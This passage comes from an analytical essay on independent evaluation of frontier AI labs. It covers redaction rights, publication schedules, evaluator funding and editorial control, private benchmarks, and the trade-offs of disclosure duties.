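| What the lab can have removed | Material in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether the redactions are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
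| Main catch | Anthropic decides what falls into a category | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No publication of results on internal-only models |

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will read only about released models. This restriction may matter most, because OpenAI's strongest models are unreleased. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, so at least somebody outside management will see them.

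Apollo's condition that OpenAI confirm what employees say limits what it can learn from them, since their interests may differ from OpenAI's. If an engineer tells Apollo about a problem and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo has to prove it some other way or leave it out, though it can say publicly that OpenAI declined. There is some reason to ask for official confirmation, because it is more reliable than an informal remark and a false one would be risky for OpenAI, but making it a condition of publication gives OpenAI too much control.

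Critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

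Embedded staff also learn launch dates and test results early, so the bans on betting that labs impose on employees should cover them too.

### What a redaction can hide

METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test of these arrangements. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

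Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it announced in October, after the work had begun. It removed most of the key evidence. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the unredacted version but accepted that this made METR's work "hard for others to verify" (White, 2026).

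Readers can learn little from a redaction alone. Suppose 20% of an evaluator's findings are bad for the lab, and 30% of both the good and the bad findings contain real trade secrets. If the lab redacts only the secrets, it removes 30% of the report, and 20% of that is bad news. If it also removes every bad finding, it redacts 44% of the report, and about 45% of that is bad news. Readers can't tell which the lab did because they don't know how many findings contained real secrets.

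The evaluator has read everything, so it knows what the lab redacted. If it can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, a lab that removes an embarrassing finding risks a complaint that may look worse than the finding. An honest lab loses very little by granting this right to comment, but the right works only if the evaluator is willing to annoy the lab that gives it access.

Evaluators with access can also compare what a lab writes in private with what it publishes. The public version of Anthropic's August report described AI as speeding up research significantly, but by less than two times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly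 two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but gave readers the wrong impression of how sure the company was.

### Four ways to publish a review

Charnock and colleagues list four options for publishing an embedded assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A bare statement is arguably worse than nothing, because the lab gets credit for inviting outsiders no matter what they found. A lab with a bad review would prefer to publish less, so the lab and the assessors need to agree on what will be published before the work starts.

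Under one proposal, the evaluator would issue detailed reports at least every three months, covering the findings, evidence, uncertainties and any earlier advice the lab hasn't followed. The evaluator would keep editorial control, and the lab would have a narrow right to redact. Serious concerns that the lab didn't resolve would go to its board and, if that failed, to the government. METR's redaction terms at Anthropic are close to those proposed.

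If evaluators publish on a fixed schedule, readers can reasonably suspect that somebody is holding a report back when it doesn't appear on time. Without a due date, they can't tell whether a missing report is being withheld or just isn't finished. OpenAI's agreements allow it to request delays, which makes sense when a report describes a weakness that the company hasn't fixed. But delays should have a maximum length, like the deadlines for disclosing software flaws, and the evaluator should be able to say that a report is being delayed.

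Labs will also argue with evaluators over drafts, often with good reason. METR (2026) handled this well when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It published its original review next to an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed.

### What evaluators owe

An evaluator should say who pays it and who can read its questions, as Epoch AI now does. Disclosure makes a biased result less persuasive, so a sponsor gains less from it. Readers can sometimes check who paid by looking at funders' accounts or grant lists. The evaluator may lose clients who want anonymity.

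An evaluator paid by the lab it evaluates has an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December.

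METR took no money from Anthropic for its November report, only free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and desks from OpenAI. This helps, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on being invited back. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, and the two intend to follow the pilot with a larger project in early 2027. A harsh report in January could put that project at risk. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI refused, which discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason.

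Giving evaluators editorial control addresses part of the same problem. An evaluator without it is in effect a contractor writing the lab's own report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Outsiders can check whether an evaluator has this control only if the contract's terms are public, so evaluators should publish those as well.

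Evaluators should also correct mistakes publicly, with a verdict on each faulty question, so that anyone with a model's answers can recalculate its score. This reduces the advantage of a lab that already knows where the answer key is wrong. Public corrections are somewhat embarrassing for the evaluator, and they reveal the questions if the test is private.

Replacing questions regularly solves some of that. Each year, an evaluator could retire a quarter of a private test, publish the retired questions so outsiders can check them for mistakes, and use the remaining ones to compare old scores with new. At the $300 to $1,000 per problem offered for FrontierMath, replacing 100 problems would cost $30,000 to $100,000, not including the cost of checking them.

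### Why private questions help unevenly

Private questions don't necessarily make scores more useful to customers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulation of six AI companies, an evaluator, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each company's model has six abilities, including coding, safety and communication, and each benchmark weights them differently.

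The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. They never see a benchmark's exact weights, but they start with a rough estimate and improve it by comparing their scores with what they expected. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator, and in others fixed rules do. Customers always follow fixed rules. A company's published score can rise but never fall, because the simulation assumes that companies report their best result.

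Dave and colleagues then compared each benchmark score with how well the model satisfied the customers whose needs were closest to what the benchmark measured. Moving from public benchmarks to private holdouts narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities counted for more in the holdout.

Suppose, for example, that a model scores 90 at coding and 50 at communication, and its customers care equally about both, so their satisfaction is 70. A public benchmark that gives coding 70% of the weight produces a score of 78, which is 8 points too high. If the holdout weights the two equally, the score falls to 70 and the gap closes. If the holdout gives coding 85%, the score rises to 84 and the gap grows to 14 points, even though nobody has seen any of the holdout's questions.

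Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. They set the customers' needs by hand, and the gap partly depends on such choices. It also arises because companies invest in what benchmarks reward, so the result is little evidence of how well holdouts prevent memorisation. Still, it suggests that evaluators should publish the mix of subjects in a holdout and check it against what users need. Outsiders could review the mix without seeing the questions, though labs would also learn what to train for.

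### Publishing the result and restricting the evidence

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, makes some material public and lets only auditors read other material. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight openly available models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They gave each model 264 hazardous requests, then the same requests rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

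Maple and colleagues publish their benchmark's method, results and known problems. For example, they disclose that they dropped one of the twelve attacks from the analysis because their evaluator couldn't handle it, and that AI judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. They withhold the exact prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, and share the evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This secrecy makes the benchmark less useful to attackers and prevents developers from training their models to recognise the specific attacks.

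The arrangement makes it riskier to publish a false result, because an auditor could later find the mistake. MLCommons has to store the evidence and vet people, and the arrangement's value depends on who counts as trusted. MLCommons consults industry partners before it publishes, and several of the paper's authors work for companies such as Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind. The people with the strongest motive to find mistakes may therefore be the least welcome, so whoever runs a scheme like this should publish its criteria and the number of requests it turns down.

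### What question and bounty writers owe

Anyone who writes a bet should ask before launch who will know the answer first and who could change it. If the bet is on whether any model will score 90% on a certain exam by 30 June, staff at the labs and at the exam will know the scores early. The exam's staff could also decide the bet by accident. A model that gets 176 of 200 questions right scores 88%, but if the staff then remove six faulty questions that it failed, its score rises to 176 out of 194, or 90.7%.

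The correction would be honest, but it would look corrupt if it came on 29 June. The question writer can prevent this by stating which version of the exam counts. The writer should also compare the least it would cost to alter the record with how much someone could win by doing so. Nobody seems to have done this for the Paris thermometer.

Anyone offering a bounty should estimate the payout for a careless or false submission, such as an exam question with a wrong answer key or an invented software flaw. If the payout would be large, they can hold back part of the prize until a second check is done, or reward accuracy as well as difficulty.

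These precautions reduce the gain from tampering and false claims, but they take a few hours of thought and often make the question duller. Betting platforms could require question writers to publish their answers with the rules. Traders have money at risk, so they would have a reason to point out what the writer had missed, unless they planned to exploit it. A platform might therefore pay a small reward for objections made before trading opens.

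### When duties do harm

Labs object that disclosure helps their rivals. This is a fair reason to redact training methods, since METR's readers could understand its conclusion without seeing them in full. But readers need the number of attempts, the test conditions and the evaluator's funding to judge a score, and rivals can do little with that information, so competition is a poor reason to hide it. Labs also object that disclosure enables misuse. That concern applies to publishing working jailbreaks, but hardly at all to publishing how often they succeed.

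But withheld evidence makes a result hard to repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare and that repeating a test may require a model's weights, EconoTimes reports. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat confidential work without publishing it. OpenAI's four assessors mostly cover separate subjects, so they won't repeat much of each other's work. Paying two teams to examine the same evidence would roughly double the cost, but that seems worthwhile for the few findings a lab relies on to decide whether to release a model.

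Heavy disclosure duties can also discourage testing. According to PulseAugur, METR acknowledges this danger in its proposals on sharing risk information and suggests that labs could give some results only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Suppose a safety test costs a lab $1 million, and the result is worth $3 million to it because it can fix problems early. If there is a 30% chance of a bad result, which would cost the lab $10 million if it became public, a duty to publish turns an expected gain of $2 million into an expected loss of $1 million.

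If the lab can keep the result private, it gains $2 million by testing. If it has to publish, it expects to lose $1 million, so it won't run the test. If a bad result goes only to a regulator and costs the lab $4 million, the lab still expects to gain $800,000, so it would run the test, though the public would learn less from it than from a published one.

The alternative is to make testing compulsory, as the EU's code does for its signatories. The lab in the example then can't avoid bad news by not testing, but it can still run a weak test, with one try per task and poor tools, and report the result truthfully. A compulsory test would be of little use unless evaluators chose the conditions themselves, or at least published them.
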